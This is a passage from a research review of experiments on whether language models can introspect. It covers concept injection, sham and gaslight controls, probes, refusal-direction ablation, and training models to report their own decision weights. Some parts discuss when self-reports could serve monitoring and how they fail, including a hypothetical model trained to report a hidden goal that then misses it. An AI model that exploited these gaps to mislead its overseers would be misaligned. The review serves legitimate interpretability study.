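- When they made the model say the concept's name before the question, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. The boost to naming was larger at every layer in both models.

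*Introspection or entropy?* tested whether a model's "yes" depends on which concept was injected. The models had to say whether they detected a thought about oceans when the injected vector was either for oceans or for something very different, such as masquerades. None of the 14 models shifted towards "yes" significantly more when the concept matched.

Lindsey's interpretation is compatible with much of this. Lindsey finds it unsurprising that a model can name the concept once it has noticed an injection, and thinks the noticing is what needs explaining. But the 20 per cent figure counts only trials in which the model both notices the injection and names the concept correctly, so it combines noticing, which may be introspective, with naming, which may not be.

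Strict scoring can also make an effect disappear. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that no answer met all of Lindsey's conditions, although Lederman and Mahowald found that the same model could detect inserted concepts and name them correctly.

The best evidence that models have some access to injected concepts comes from *Latent Introspection* by Pearson-Vogel, Vaněk and colleagues (2026), which tested Qwen 32B with injections into an earlier part of the conversation. The model detected only 0.3 per cent of them at first, but 39.9 per cent when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI might work. False alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, their summary of the same work, explains that injection moves the model's logits slightly towards "yes" even when its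 answer is "no", so a model can hold a signal that its answer doesn't reveal.

The information also improved the model's choice among nine concepts. The mutual information between the injected and chosen concepts rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to about 3.2 (perfect identification). Random noise could not produce this link, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that leakage could, because attention can still fetch the altered activations and make the concept's name more likely. The experiment doesn't show whether the model recognises the concept or is only more inclined to say it.

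If Lederman and Mahowald are right, when a model answers "Yes, I detect a thought about apples," its report of detecting a thought is grounded, but its claim that the thought is about apples is invented. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was. A listener cannot tell from the wording which part of the answer is grounded and which is invented.

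### Injections and unusual prompts

A model that reports an injection may have detected only that something is odd. In Lindsey's experiment, injections and oddness always occur together. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated them with a "gaslight" condition, in which they injected nothing into the activations and instead added an instruction to the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X."

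The models first chose between the same two options Lindsey used, an injected thought or nothing. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B gave very few false alarms in ordinary sham trials and detected a fair share of injections. But both also reported injected thoughts in many gaslight trials. Without that result, Llama would appear considerably more introspective than the Claude models.

That error is partly excusable, because a model told that it is obsessed with a topic may well have unusual activations, and "injected thought" was the closer of the two available answers. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injected thought", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B had largely reproduced Lindsey's results with two options, but it too failed with three.

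One of Lindsey's experiments suggests that Claude models can tell text from injected concepts in some circumstances. Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while a model read a sentence. When asked what word it was thinking of, the model often named one related to the concept, and when asked to repeat the sentence, it could copy it exactly. All the Claude models did much better than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. However, each question specified which kind of information to retrieve so, unlike the models in the gaslight experiment, these models never had to work out whether a concept came from the text or from an injection.

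Lindsey had already suggested that an anomaly detector could explain the main result. It would have to be fairly sophisticated, because what counts as a normal activation depends on the prompt. It would also have to respond to more than the size of a disturbance, because random vectors had to be four times as large as the usual concept vectors before Opus 4.1 detected any, and it then detected only 9 in 100. This may be partly because random vectors mostly point in directions the model doesn't use.

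### Second-order computation

Singh and colleagues argue that a correct report based on activations no outsider can see shows introspection only if it also involves second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations. For example, "this review is negative" is a first-order judgment, while "I have classified this review as negative" and "something has altered my normal representation of this review" are second-order.

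A model uses its activations for everything it does, so using them can't be enough for introspection. When a model judges the sentiment of a review, it reads the answer from its activations, but nobody would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate, and the state it reports would directly cause its output, but the rule would not represent that state as the model's own.

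This standard is stricter than Lindsey's first three criteria, which the size rule would meet. The rule might be good enough for an operator who only wants to know whether someone has tampered with a model. But it can report only one thing, so its success would be no reason to trust what the model says about its goals or the causes of its decisions. Evidence of second-order computation would give some reason to expect a more general ability, although Lindsey thinks several narrow mechanisms are the simplest explanation for even Claude's results.

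Some earlier experiments don't establish that models use information unavailable to outsiders. In one, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations and gave the model examples from each group. The model could then classify new sentences, which looked like knowledge of its own activations. But Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's input, before any layer had processed it, and the classifier did at least as well as the model. The groups reflected properties of the sentences, so the model could have learned to sort them without monitoring its activations.

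They found the same problem in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model was given false information that conflicted with what it had learned in training, such as that the capital of France is Rome, not Paris. The model had to rate how strongly it held each belief internally, on a three-level scale. Llama 3-70B's ratings were correct 46 per cent of the time for the true belief and 54 per cent for the false one. A classifier that saw only the two city names scored 49 and 57 per cent, possibly because famous places produce stronger beliefs.

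These comparisons show that the models didn't need privileged access to succeed, but not whether they used it. Singh and colleagues also created groups that no longer matched the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group. This is weaker evidence against introspection than it might appear, because the new groups reflected an arbitrary pattern in the activations, and a system could have good access to some of its states without access to every pattern in them.

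### Where and how strong the injection was

A commenter on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes a test in which every trial contains an injection, so a general tendency to say "yes" does not improve a model's score. The experimenter injects a concept into one of five sentences and asks the model which one. A model that detects only that something is odd will be right one time in five. The commenter reports that accuracy rose with model size.

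*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) describes partial introspection in Llama-3.1-8B, a very small model by current standards. As the title suggests, the model could judge the strength of an injection better than it could identify the injected concept.

Both results are hard to explain as a bias towards one answer, and they show that models can use information about a disturbance for more than a yes-or-no report. Anomaly detection could still explain them. A model could locate the injection by finding the sentence with the least normal activations, and judge its strength by how abnormal they are. Neither task requires the model to represent the activations as its own or to know the concept. A harder test would inject a concept into one sentence and put something strange in the text of another, combining the location test with the gaslight condition.

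Training can give models an ability that ordinary models lack. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to report concepts briefly injected into its activations, and the model correctly identified concepts it had not seen in training. This makes it more plausible that developers could train models to make reliable reports of this kind. The result is weak evidence about models without this training, because the training may have created a mechanism for this one task.

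### Shiller's reproduction across many models

In the review *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reproduced the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that much of what looks like introspection can be explained in other ways, which generally weakens the case for it. Shiller doesn't claim to have ruled introspection out.

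Shiller also examined how a model's accuracy relates to its tendency to deny having mental states on the grounds that it is an AI. These denials could hide a real ability to notice inserted concepts, as may have happened in Qwen 32B before it received information about introspection. They also keep false alarms low, which makes a model look better at detecting insertions than it is.

The conclusion depends partly on how likely introspection seemed beforehand, and Shiller assumes that we shouldn't expect it from current training. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* gives reasons for this view. A model first learns to predict text that others wrote, which requires a good model of human authors more than a good model of itself. Later training rewards helpful replies and correct solutions, and a model can usually judge those by rereading its text. Lindsey's prefilling experiment suggests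 one exception, since a model that can check its earlier predictions is better at spotting words it did not choose. But a mechanism that developed for that purpose need not extend to other kinds of introspection.

Outside researchers can't test whether the models most likely to introspect notice injected concepts. To inject a concept, a researcher must change the activations in the middle of a computation, which requires access to the model's weights. Companies such as Anthropic let customers exchange text with their leading models but keep the weights private. Singh and colleagues therefore could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on Claude. Their results show that simpler explanations work for some open models, but don't show that they work for Opus 4.1.

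There is some evidence that Claude might differ. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, performed best. But capability was not strongly related to performance among the other Claude models, so the apparent trend rests on two closely related models. Shiller argues that because open models can produce similar results without introspection, researchers with access to private models now have to show that theirs are different. Anthropic's researchers could do much of this with existing methods, for example by giving Claude the gaslight test with three options and comparing its logits on detection and factual questions.

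## Internal information that does not reach the model's answer

When a model fails to report an internal change, the change may have left no usable trace, or it may have left one that doesn't affect the model's answer. Researchers can tell these cases apart in open models by reading both the activations and the answer from the same kind of trial. Ferrara (2026) did this in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, taking more than 78,000 measurements across eight models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters.

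### Three controls

Ferrara starts from ordinary test questions, such as school arithmetic problems. The model processes each question once normally and once while the experimenter alters one component, for example by zeroing or scaling its activations. It must then say whether its computation changed and how confident it is. Ferrara compares the answers with three controls:

- **Sham trials.** As in concept injection, a model gets no credit for always reporting a change.
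- **Random changes with a matched impact.** The experimenter pushes the activations in a random direction, just hard enough to disturb the model's next-token probabilities as much as the targeted alteration does. A model that reports both equally often may have noticed a disturbance, but not the particular thing that changed.
- **A reader who sees only the text.** An unaltered copy of the model answers the same questions from the visible text. If it does as well, the altered model may simply have noticed damage in its own writing.

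These controls were weaker in practice than designed. Ferrara closely matched the impact of the random and targeted changes only for Qwen2.5-7B. The random change disturbed Mistral-7B's output about 40 per cent more than the targeted one did, and for the other six models Ferrara matched only the size of the changes. In the main experiment the model answered before writing anything else, so the text-only reader had only the question to work from. These gaps would seriously weaken a positive result, but they matter less here because the models' answers didn't even distinguish real alterations from sham trials.

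### How close to chance the reports were

For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC depends only on how often the model says "yes" in each condition:

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of "yes" after an alteration − share of "yes" in sham trials) ÷ 2

In 11,216 pairs of trials with Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the two shares differed by 0.14 percentage points, or roughly 16 extra "yes" answers. That gives an AUROC of about 0.5007.

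A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that an effect is absent, because the experiment may be too small to find it. A very large experiment has the opposite problem. Ferrara's estimate differs significantly from chance, but the difference is useless in practice. Ferrara therefore used an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out every effect larger than some margin. It combines two one-sided tests, one against an AUROC above 0.5 plus the margin and one against an AUROC below 0.5 minus the margin. Ferrara worked backwards to find the smallest margin that passes both:

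smallest margin = estimated AUROC − 0.5 + *z* × standard error

Here *z* depends on how strict the test is and equals 1.645 at the 5 per cent level. The smallest margin the data ruled out at that level was 0.11 percentage points, and they ruled out 0.15 points even under a far stricter test (p < 0.0001). No monitoring scheme could use such a small advantage.

The bound comes from only two of the eight models. The experiment with all eight produced 508 usable pairs, too few for precise estimates of single models. The bound also depends on Ferrara's decision to exclude pairs with answers that the scoring software couldn't read. Such answers were more common after alterations, and counting them as "no change" moved the estimate below chance, by 32 times its original size. Neither method gives any sign of detection, but the choice between them affects the estimate far more than the random error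 that the equivalence test measures.

The models also gave nearly constant answers. In the eight-model experiment, Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, while Mistral-7B answered that something had in 95 per cent of altered trials and 90 per cent of sham trials. Constant answers can hide a small shift towards "yes", as they did in Qwen 32B. Ferrara's test is therefore a good measure of what a listener can learn from the answers, but it could miss a weaker internal signal.

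### What a probe and a trained model could do

Ferrara trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to tell altered runs from sham runs. At the altered layer, the probe was right 95.8 per cent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0 per cent for Mistral-7B; chance was 50 per cent. At the later layers Ferrara tested, it made no errors on 48 test cases.

Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 400 altered and 400 sham examples. The copy then classified 100 new alterations and 100 sham trials without a mistake, though its true error rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. A model of this type can therefore learn to report such changes, and the procedure can detect this ability when it exists.

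Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the verbal report. The results support this, but reporting the state may be harder than they suggest. The probe and the fine-tuned copy both learned from labelled examples, which the ordinary models never saw. The probe also used activations averaged over the whole prompt, while a model has to bring the information to the position where it writes its answer. And the alteration used for the fine-tuned copy replaced the activations at the first three tokens with a random direction, which may be easier to detect than scaling.

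One self-report, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence, did carry some of the information. The model always answered that nothing had changed, but its average confidence in that answer was 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 in sham trials. Confidence alone separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647 (95 per cent interval 0.572 to 0.723). This was the largest of eight such estimates, so it is probably somewhat inflated. Only one other model showed a similar pattern, and it was weaker.

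The alteration might lower the model's confidence in any answer, including one about the capital of France, so lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean the model is indirectly reporting the alteration. An experimenter could test this by making the same alteration and asking how confident the model is in unrelated facts. Whatever the result, a tester who records only the yes-or-no answer would lose the model's stated confidence, which is the only useful part of its reply.

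### Models that notice noise

Other models of similar or somewhat larger size can report some disturbances very well. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models of 8 to 36 billion parameters. They disturbed a model's activations at every layer while it read one sentence. Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest, and Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to each activation. Neither represents a concept, so they can't push a model towards naming one.

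When the models were shown two sentences and asked which one had been disturbed, all of them reached about 80 per cent accuracy or better once the disturbance was strong enough, and most made no errors. At the same strengths, they still answered questions such as "Which sentence was about animals?" almost perfectly, so they weren't just picking the disturbed sentence whatever the question.

When given a single sentence and a yes-or-no question, no model reported a disturbance in more than 12.6 per cent of undisturbed trials. At the highest disturbance strengths that left the models able to answer simple questions, most models answered "yes" for at least 66 per cent of the sentences with dropout and 95.9 per cent of those with noise. Two Qwen models could also identify the kind of disturbance. When Fornasiere and colleagues called the options "masking" and "jitter", Qwen3-32B correctly chose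 "jitter" for 86.7 per cent of the sentences with the strongest noise. None of 50 unrelated label pairs, such as "X" and "Y", produced this pattern, so the model seems to have connected the disturbance with the meaning of the words.

These results don't contradict Ferrara's, because disturbing a whole sentence at every layer is a much bigger change than altering one component. Ferrara's controls also suggest that the type of change matters. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 6.7 per cent of trials with the targeted alteration, 4.5 per cent of sham trials and 38 per cent of trials with a random push. Seven of the eight models reported random pushes more often than targeted alterations. The random pushes may have been more disruptive, since Ferrara didn't match their impact for most models. But the controls show that some of these models can report a change in their activations, which is more than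 the main result suggests.

### Three ways to lose the information

When a probe can read something that a model doesn't report, at least three faults could be responsible. They call for different remedies:

| Fault | What happens to the information | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| No route to speech | It stays in the activations, and nothing carries it to the place where the model forms its answer. | Training that builds a route |
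| A blocked route | It reaches the later layers, but a default answer outweighs it. | A stronger signal, a better prompt or a weaker default |
| A route trained to say something else | It could reach the answer, but the model has learned a fixed reply to questions about itself. | Removing the learned reply, or a question that doesn't trigger it |

A default "no" and a trained denial can produce the same sentence. The default should affect any question the model is unsure about, while the trained denial should mainly affect questions about the model's own states.

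### When there is no route

A probe's success is weak evidence that a model could have reported something. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence had changed. Their probe read the activations at the position where the model would answer, which makes the comparison fairer than Ferrara's. They followed OLMo 3 32B, whose developers publish copies from throughout its training.

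| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| After pretraining | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even before training, when the network's weights were random, the probe did much better than the 11.1 per cent expected from guessing. Attention mixes information from different positions whatever the weights are, so traces of a large disturbance spread through the network. The probe's success on the untrained network is therefore not evidence that the network knows which sentence changed but can't express it.

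After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was almost perfectly accurate, but the model's answers were no better than guesses. It looks as if the information was present but could not reach the answer, although a model this early in training may also be unable to interpret the question. By the end of pretraining, the model could usually answer correctly without task-specific training or post-training. The connection between internal information and answers can therefore develop as a model learns to predict text.

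Information from some layers reaches the model's answer less reliably than information from others. When Rubin and colleagues injected the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished base model was right only 37.7 per cent of the time, while the probe still reached 83.1 per cent. Ferrara's main experiment altered activations only at layer 16, so its result could partly reflect the choice of layer.

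Whether a model reports an internal change also depends on how well it detects that change. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, compared concepts that three models located accurately with concepts they located poorly. In the most important attention heads (the separate units within each attention layer), the accurately located concepts produced changes that were only 8 to 22 per cent larger by the main measure. But the heads' queries, which determine what a head attends to, responded to those changes 20 to 80 per cent more strongly. A large change can therefore go unreported because little in the network is set up to detect it.

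### When a default answer wins

The Qwen 32B experiment, in which an informative prompt raised detection of earlier injections from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, also provides more direct evidence that internal information can be blocked before it reaches the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts at layers 21 to 42 of 64 and used the logit lens to trace how the answer formed. The logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens, applies the model's last step to an intermediate layer to show which token is most likely at that point. Injection and sham trials began to differ at about layer 48. The difference peaked between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100 per cent with the informative prompt. That probability then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

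The drop may have explanations other than the last layers suppressing a finished answer. Intermediate layers aren't trained to produce output directly, so a high probability of "yes" there may overstate the evidence. The last layers might also correct an earlier error. Changing those layers and checking whether reports became more accurate would help test these explanations, but the researchers only observed the layers.

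The informative prompt also does not seem to work mainly through the information it contains. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without explaining how they had made it so, the average of the detection rate and the correct-denial rate was 68 per cent. It rose to 84 per cent when they added meaningless filler text of the same length as the informative document. A prompt that wrongly said they had changed the model's weights worked about as well as the accurate one. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document lowered this score from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, which is below chance. A denial in response to one prompt therefore tells a safety assessor little about how the model would respond to another.

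Zou and colleagues gave models ten labelled tokens and asked them to name the one with an injected concept or answer "none". To test causes directly, they recorded the outputs of individual attention heads in one run and inserted them into another. In each model, one or two "router" heads supplied the position, and 32 "gate" heads in earlier layers influenced whether the model named any position.

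Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs in an injected run made the model answer "none", denying the change, much more often. This happened even when the router heads, which normally deliver the position of the injection, supplied it. When the gate outputs came from an injection at one position and the router outputs from an injection at another, the model named the router's position in about 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate's in 3 to 5 per cent.

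This is the clearest demonstration that one part of a network can block information that another part supplies. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and the researchers chose the concepts because the models located them well. The result shows that such a block can exist when experimenters create it, but not that it causes most failures in ordinary use.

Macar and colleagues describe a related mechanism in the MLPs of Gemma 3 27B. Certain features promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing unusual has happened. An injected concept activates many other features, which each supply a little evidence and together suppress the "no" features. When the researchers returned the "no" features to their normal activity during injections, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. A model with this mechanism denies an injection when the evidence is too weak to suppress the "no"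 features.

### Refusal and the threshold for "yes"

Macar and colleagues suspected that training to refuse requests also discourages models from reporting internal states. They estimated a refusal direction at each layer by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. They then removed part of the activation along that direction:

new activation = activation − *w* × (component along the refusal direction)

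The weight *w* sets how much of the refusal directions is removed. Removing them raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The share of trials in which the model both noticed an injection and named the right concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent. Removing refusal directions also helped in the four other models tested, though much less in some, and removing random directions mostly did not help.

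A model can detect more injections without having better access to its internal information. Suppose that it says "yes" whenever an internal score passes a threshold, and that the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in sham trials and 1.8 in injection trials. With a threshold of 3.04, the model would detect 11 per cent of injections and give false alarms in about 0.1 per cent of sham trials, which an experiment could easily record as zero. Lowering the threshold to 1.45 would raise detection to 64 per cent and false alarms to 7 per cent, even though the scores stayed the same. These rates are close to those the researchers found, so removing the refusal directions may have made the model more willing to say "yes" without making it any better at telling injections from sham trials.

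The higher threshold can still be counted as a blocked route, because it hides information that the model has. But the right threshold depends on how the reports are used. An operator may accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases if they check every report by hand, but may not if they shut the system down after each report.

### How far trained denial explains the gap

If assistants' trained habit of denying thoughts and feelings caused the missing reports, questions that don't mention a model's inner workings should get better answers. The vague question about a "salient" concept and the effect of refusal directions both fit that prediction.

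Other evidence suggests a broader cause. One of the models in the noise experiments, Olmo 3.1 32B, located disturbed sentences accurately but rarely said "yes" when asked whether a sentence had been disturbed. Fornasiere and colleagues put the same question to copies of the model from each stage of its training. Copies from later stages answered "no" more often, but they did so for any question without a clear answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads before the model saw the sentence. A habit of denying mental states wouldn't explain the coin answers, so at least in this model, the reluctance to say "yes" looks like a general default to "no" when the answer is unclear.

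Post-training adds denials, but it also helps a model tell whether there has been an injection. Before post-training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection in about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues traced the improvement in Olmo to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Preference data without any safety examples still produced the ability, while safety examples alone produced only a small and uncertain gain. Removing the refusal directions from Gemma also left its "no" features in place. The tendency to answer "no" by default causes missed detections, but it is therefore also part of what makes a "yes" informative. A developer who simply trained it away could end up with a model that again says "yes" whether or not there was an injection.

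The character that a model plays also affects what it reports. When Macar and colleagues presented the test as a conversation between Alice and Bob, or asked for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state, Gemma reported injections that hadn't happened. In a story, an AI that notices something strange makes a more natural scene than one that notices nothing. Prompts that stop a model from making its usual denials can therefore lead it to make up reports instead.

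Claims about experience are especially hard to interpret because researchers can't add a known experience to a model and compare the result with a sham trial, as they can with a concept. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) found that a Llama model claimed experience much more often when they suppressed features associated with deception and role-play, and less often when they strengthened them. The model's usual denials may be insincere, or suppressing the features may weaken a learned denial and bring back the first-person claims of experience common in its human-written training data. The features may also affect more than deception and role-play. The result shows that something inside the model controls whether it claims experience, but it doesn't establish which answer is true.

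### Training a model to report

Training can create a missing route from internal information to the model's answer, as Ferrara's fine-tuned copy shows, and it can strengthen a weak one. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to add to Gemma's activations in every trial. On 100 concepts not used in training, adding the vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Lowering the detection threshold alone would be unlikely to produce such a large gain without false alarms.

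A model may also learn to give correct reports that don't depend on the internal signal they describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report internal signals, such as the activation of a particular neuron, using only examples of correct reports. The reports tracked the signals when these varied naturally with the text, but tracked them poorly when the experimenters changed the signals directly. The models had apparently learned to infer the signal from something that usually went with it. Including examples with directly changed signals in the training removed most of this problem.

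For example, a developer might train a model to report when it is pursuing a hidden goal, using conversations in which certain topics usually accompany the goal. The model could score well by reporting the goal whenever those topics came up, and then fail to report it when they were absent. Testing only on similar conversations would not reveal this fault, so the developer would also have to change the model's internal state while keeping the text the same.

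## Whether models can describe their own decision rules, with and without training

A safety assessor more often wants to know about a model's ordinary decisions than about disturbances that experimenters create, such as injected concepts and zeroed components. For example, the assessor may want to know whether the model would follow a user's wrong suggestion or how heavily it weighs price against quality. Researchers can compare the model's reports about these decisions with its actual choices, even without access to its activations.

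### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues gave models a prompt and asked, for example, what the second character of their answer would be. The models had to reply without writing out the answer first. Before training, they did about as well as if they had always given the most common reply. The researchers then trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. Its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

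Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time after the same kind of training. GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time after training on the same records of that behaviour. Llama was also worse at predicting GPT-4o than GPT-4o was at predicting itself. More training examples did not close the gap.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its old and new behaviour differed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. The predictions were therefore based at least partly on the model's current behaviour.

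Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might first work out that it would say "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Singh and colleagues point out that self-simulation uses privileged access but doesn't require a model to represent anything about its own states. Self-simulation also reveals only what the model would do, which a tester could find out by running the model.

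The advantage disappeared on a question that matters more for safety: whether the model would change its answer under pressure, such as a user asking "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent.

Llama's advantage over GPT-4o might come from the many differences between the two models, in which case a near-twin of Llama might do just as well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training. They measured which of two sentences each model found more probable, then asked it which was better English. A model's answers tended to match the probabilities of similar models, but they matched its own no better than those of its near-twins. A second experiment, on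 predicting words, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so they understood the questions. Their answers may have come from training text about grammar, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of addition seems to have come from training text about arithmetic. The results of Song and colleagues are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues did not train the models to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before such training.

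### Choices based on random weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report why they choose as they do. They set up 100 characters, each with one type of decision to make, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. The options in each decision differed on five attributes, and every attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher score:

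score = sum over the five attributes of (weight × attribute value)

The attribute values are rescaled, for example to run from 0 to 1. In this invented example, Macbeth chooses between two flats:

| Attribute | Weight | Flat A | Flat B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −54 | −18 |
| Ceiling height | +20 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 12 |
| Natural light | +90 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 54 | 36 |
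| Nearby shops | −10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −8 | −2 |
| Quiet | +40 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 28 | 20 |
| **Total** | | | | **30** | **48** |

Most buyers would want flat A, which is larger, brighter and quieter. Macbeth chooses flat B, mainly because he dislikes large flats.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. The examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used their answers to estimate the weights they had learned. These estimates were close to the intended weights (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a decision and state only how much each attribute counted.

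| Correlation between reported weights and the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model, which never saw the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

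Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. GPT-4o's reports therefore shared about 29 per cent of their variation with the weights behind its choices before training on reports, and about 55 per cent afterwards. The researchers trained the model by showing it the true weights for half of the characters, then tested it on the other half. Plunkett and colleagues consider the improved correlations similar to the correlation of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people.

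### Guessing, rereading and remembering

Guessing can't explain the reports about the trained preferences, because the weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike large flats as to like them. The original models, which could only guess, produced reports almost unrelated to the weights. The trained models also couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading their choices, because they made those choices in other conversations.

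They could, however, have recalled a stored fact. Training on Macbeth's choices might have taught the model how to choose for him and, separately, that he dislikes large flats, just as it knows from the play that he is ambitious. It could then state the fact without using whatever produces the choices. Plunkett and colleagues accept that training may have disposed models to report accurately without looking inward. Such reports would become wrong if later training changed the choices but not the stored fact.

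The improvement on existing preferences could have other explanations too. Those preferences largely follow common sense, so the training might have made the models better at guessing what people want, or at expressing their guesses on a scale from −100 to 100. Comparing their reports with a second model's guesses would show how much of the improvement came from better self-knowledge.

### Accurate reports appear after good decisions

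In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, which let them look for the source of the reports. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices alone and compared copies saved at two points in training. In the early copy, the weights behind the choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but the reported weights correlated with those behind the choices at only about 0.25. After three times as much training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

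A model can therefore become good at a task long before it can accurately describe how it decides, and some models may never learn to describe it. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report their new preferences accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters even tended to report the opposite of the preferences their choices showed, and the researchers can't explain why. Gemma-4 31B learned to report accurately without a long delay after learning to choose.

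The difference between the two copies seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. When the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer, the removal affected the later copy's choices and reports five to six layers earlier than the early copy's. This fits how a transformer computes, because a preference that first appears in a late layer can still change a choice, but few layers remain to turn it into a stated weight. When the researchers trained a 40-layer model but allowed changes only in its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate than when they trained all the layers.

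Atkinson and colleagues then looked for signs that choices and reports use the same stored preference. They added small sets of weights, called adapters, to the early and late copies and trained each adapter for one new character. They then scored how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns of scores was 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't, where 1 would mean identical patterns.

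They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on the other. In the accurate models, they needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is evidence against a separate stored fact, because a change to a shared preference would change both the choice and the report. But it doesn't show that the model observes its decisions as it makes them, since both tasks could use the same stored preference.

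The similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't yet certify an individual model. An accurate model with a low score might be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but not grounded.

### Training models to explain their own computations

To check reports about a model's internal workings, researchers need to get the correct answers from inside the network. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing interpretability methods to do this, and trained models to answer three types of question:

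- **What does a feature represent?** If a pattern in the activations is strongest for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer might be "city names".
- **What would happen if part of the computation changed?** The researchers ran the prompt "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The model had to say whether the output would change, and to what.
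- **Which part of the prompt mattered?** The model had to say whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were missing, and to what.

The table shows how often the full answer was correct when the questions were about Qwen3-8B:

| Model that answers | Replaced activations | Missing hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
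| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a very large difference. Without it, Qwen3-8B predicted that its answer would change on only 8.6 per cent of the hint questions, but its answer changed on about half. Models similarly leave influential hints out of their explanations.

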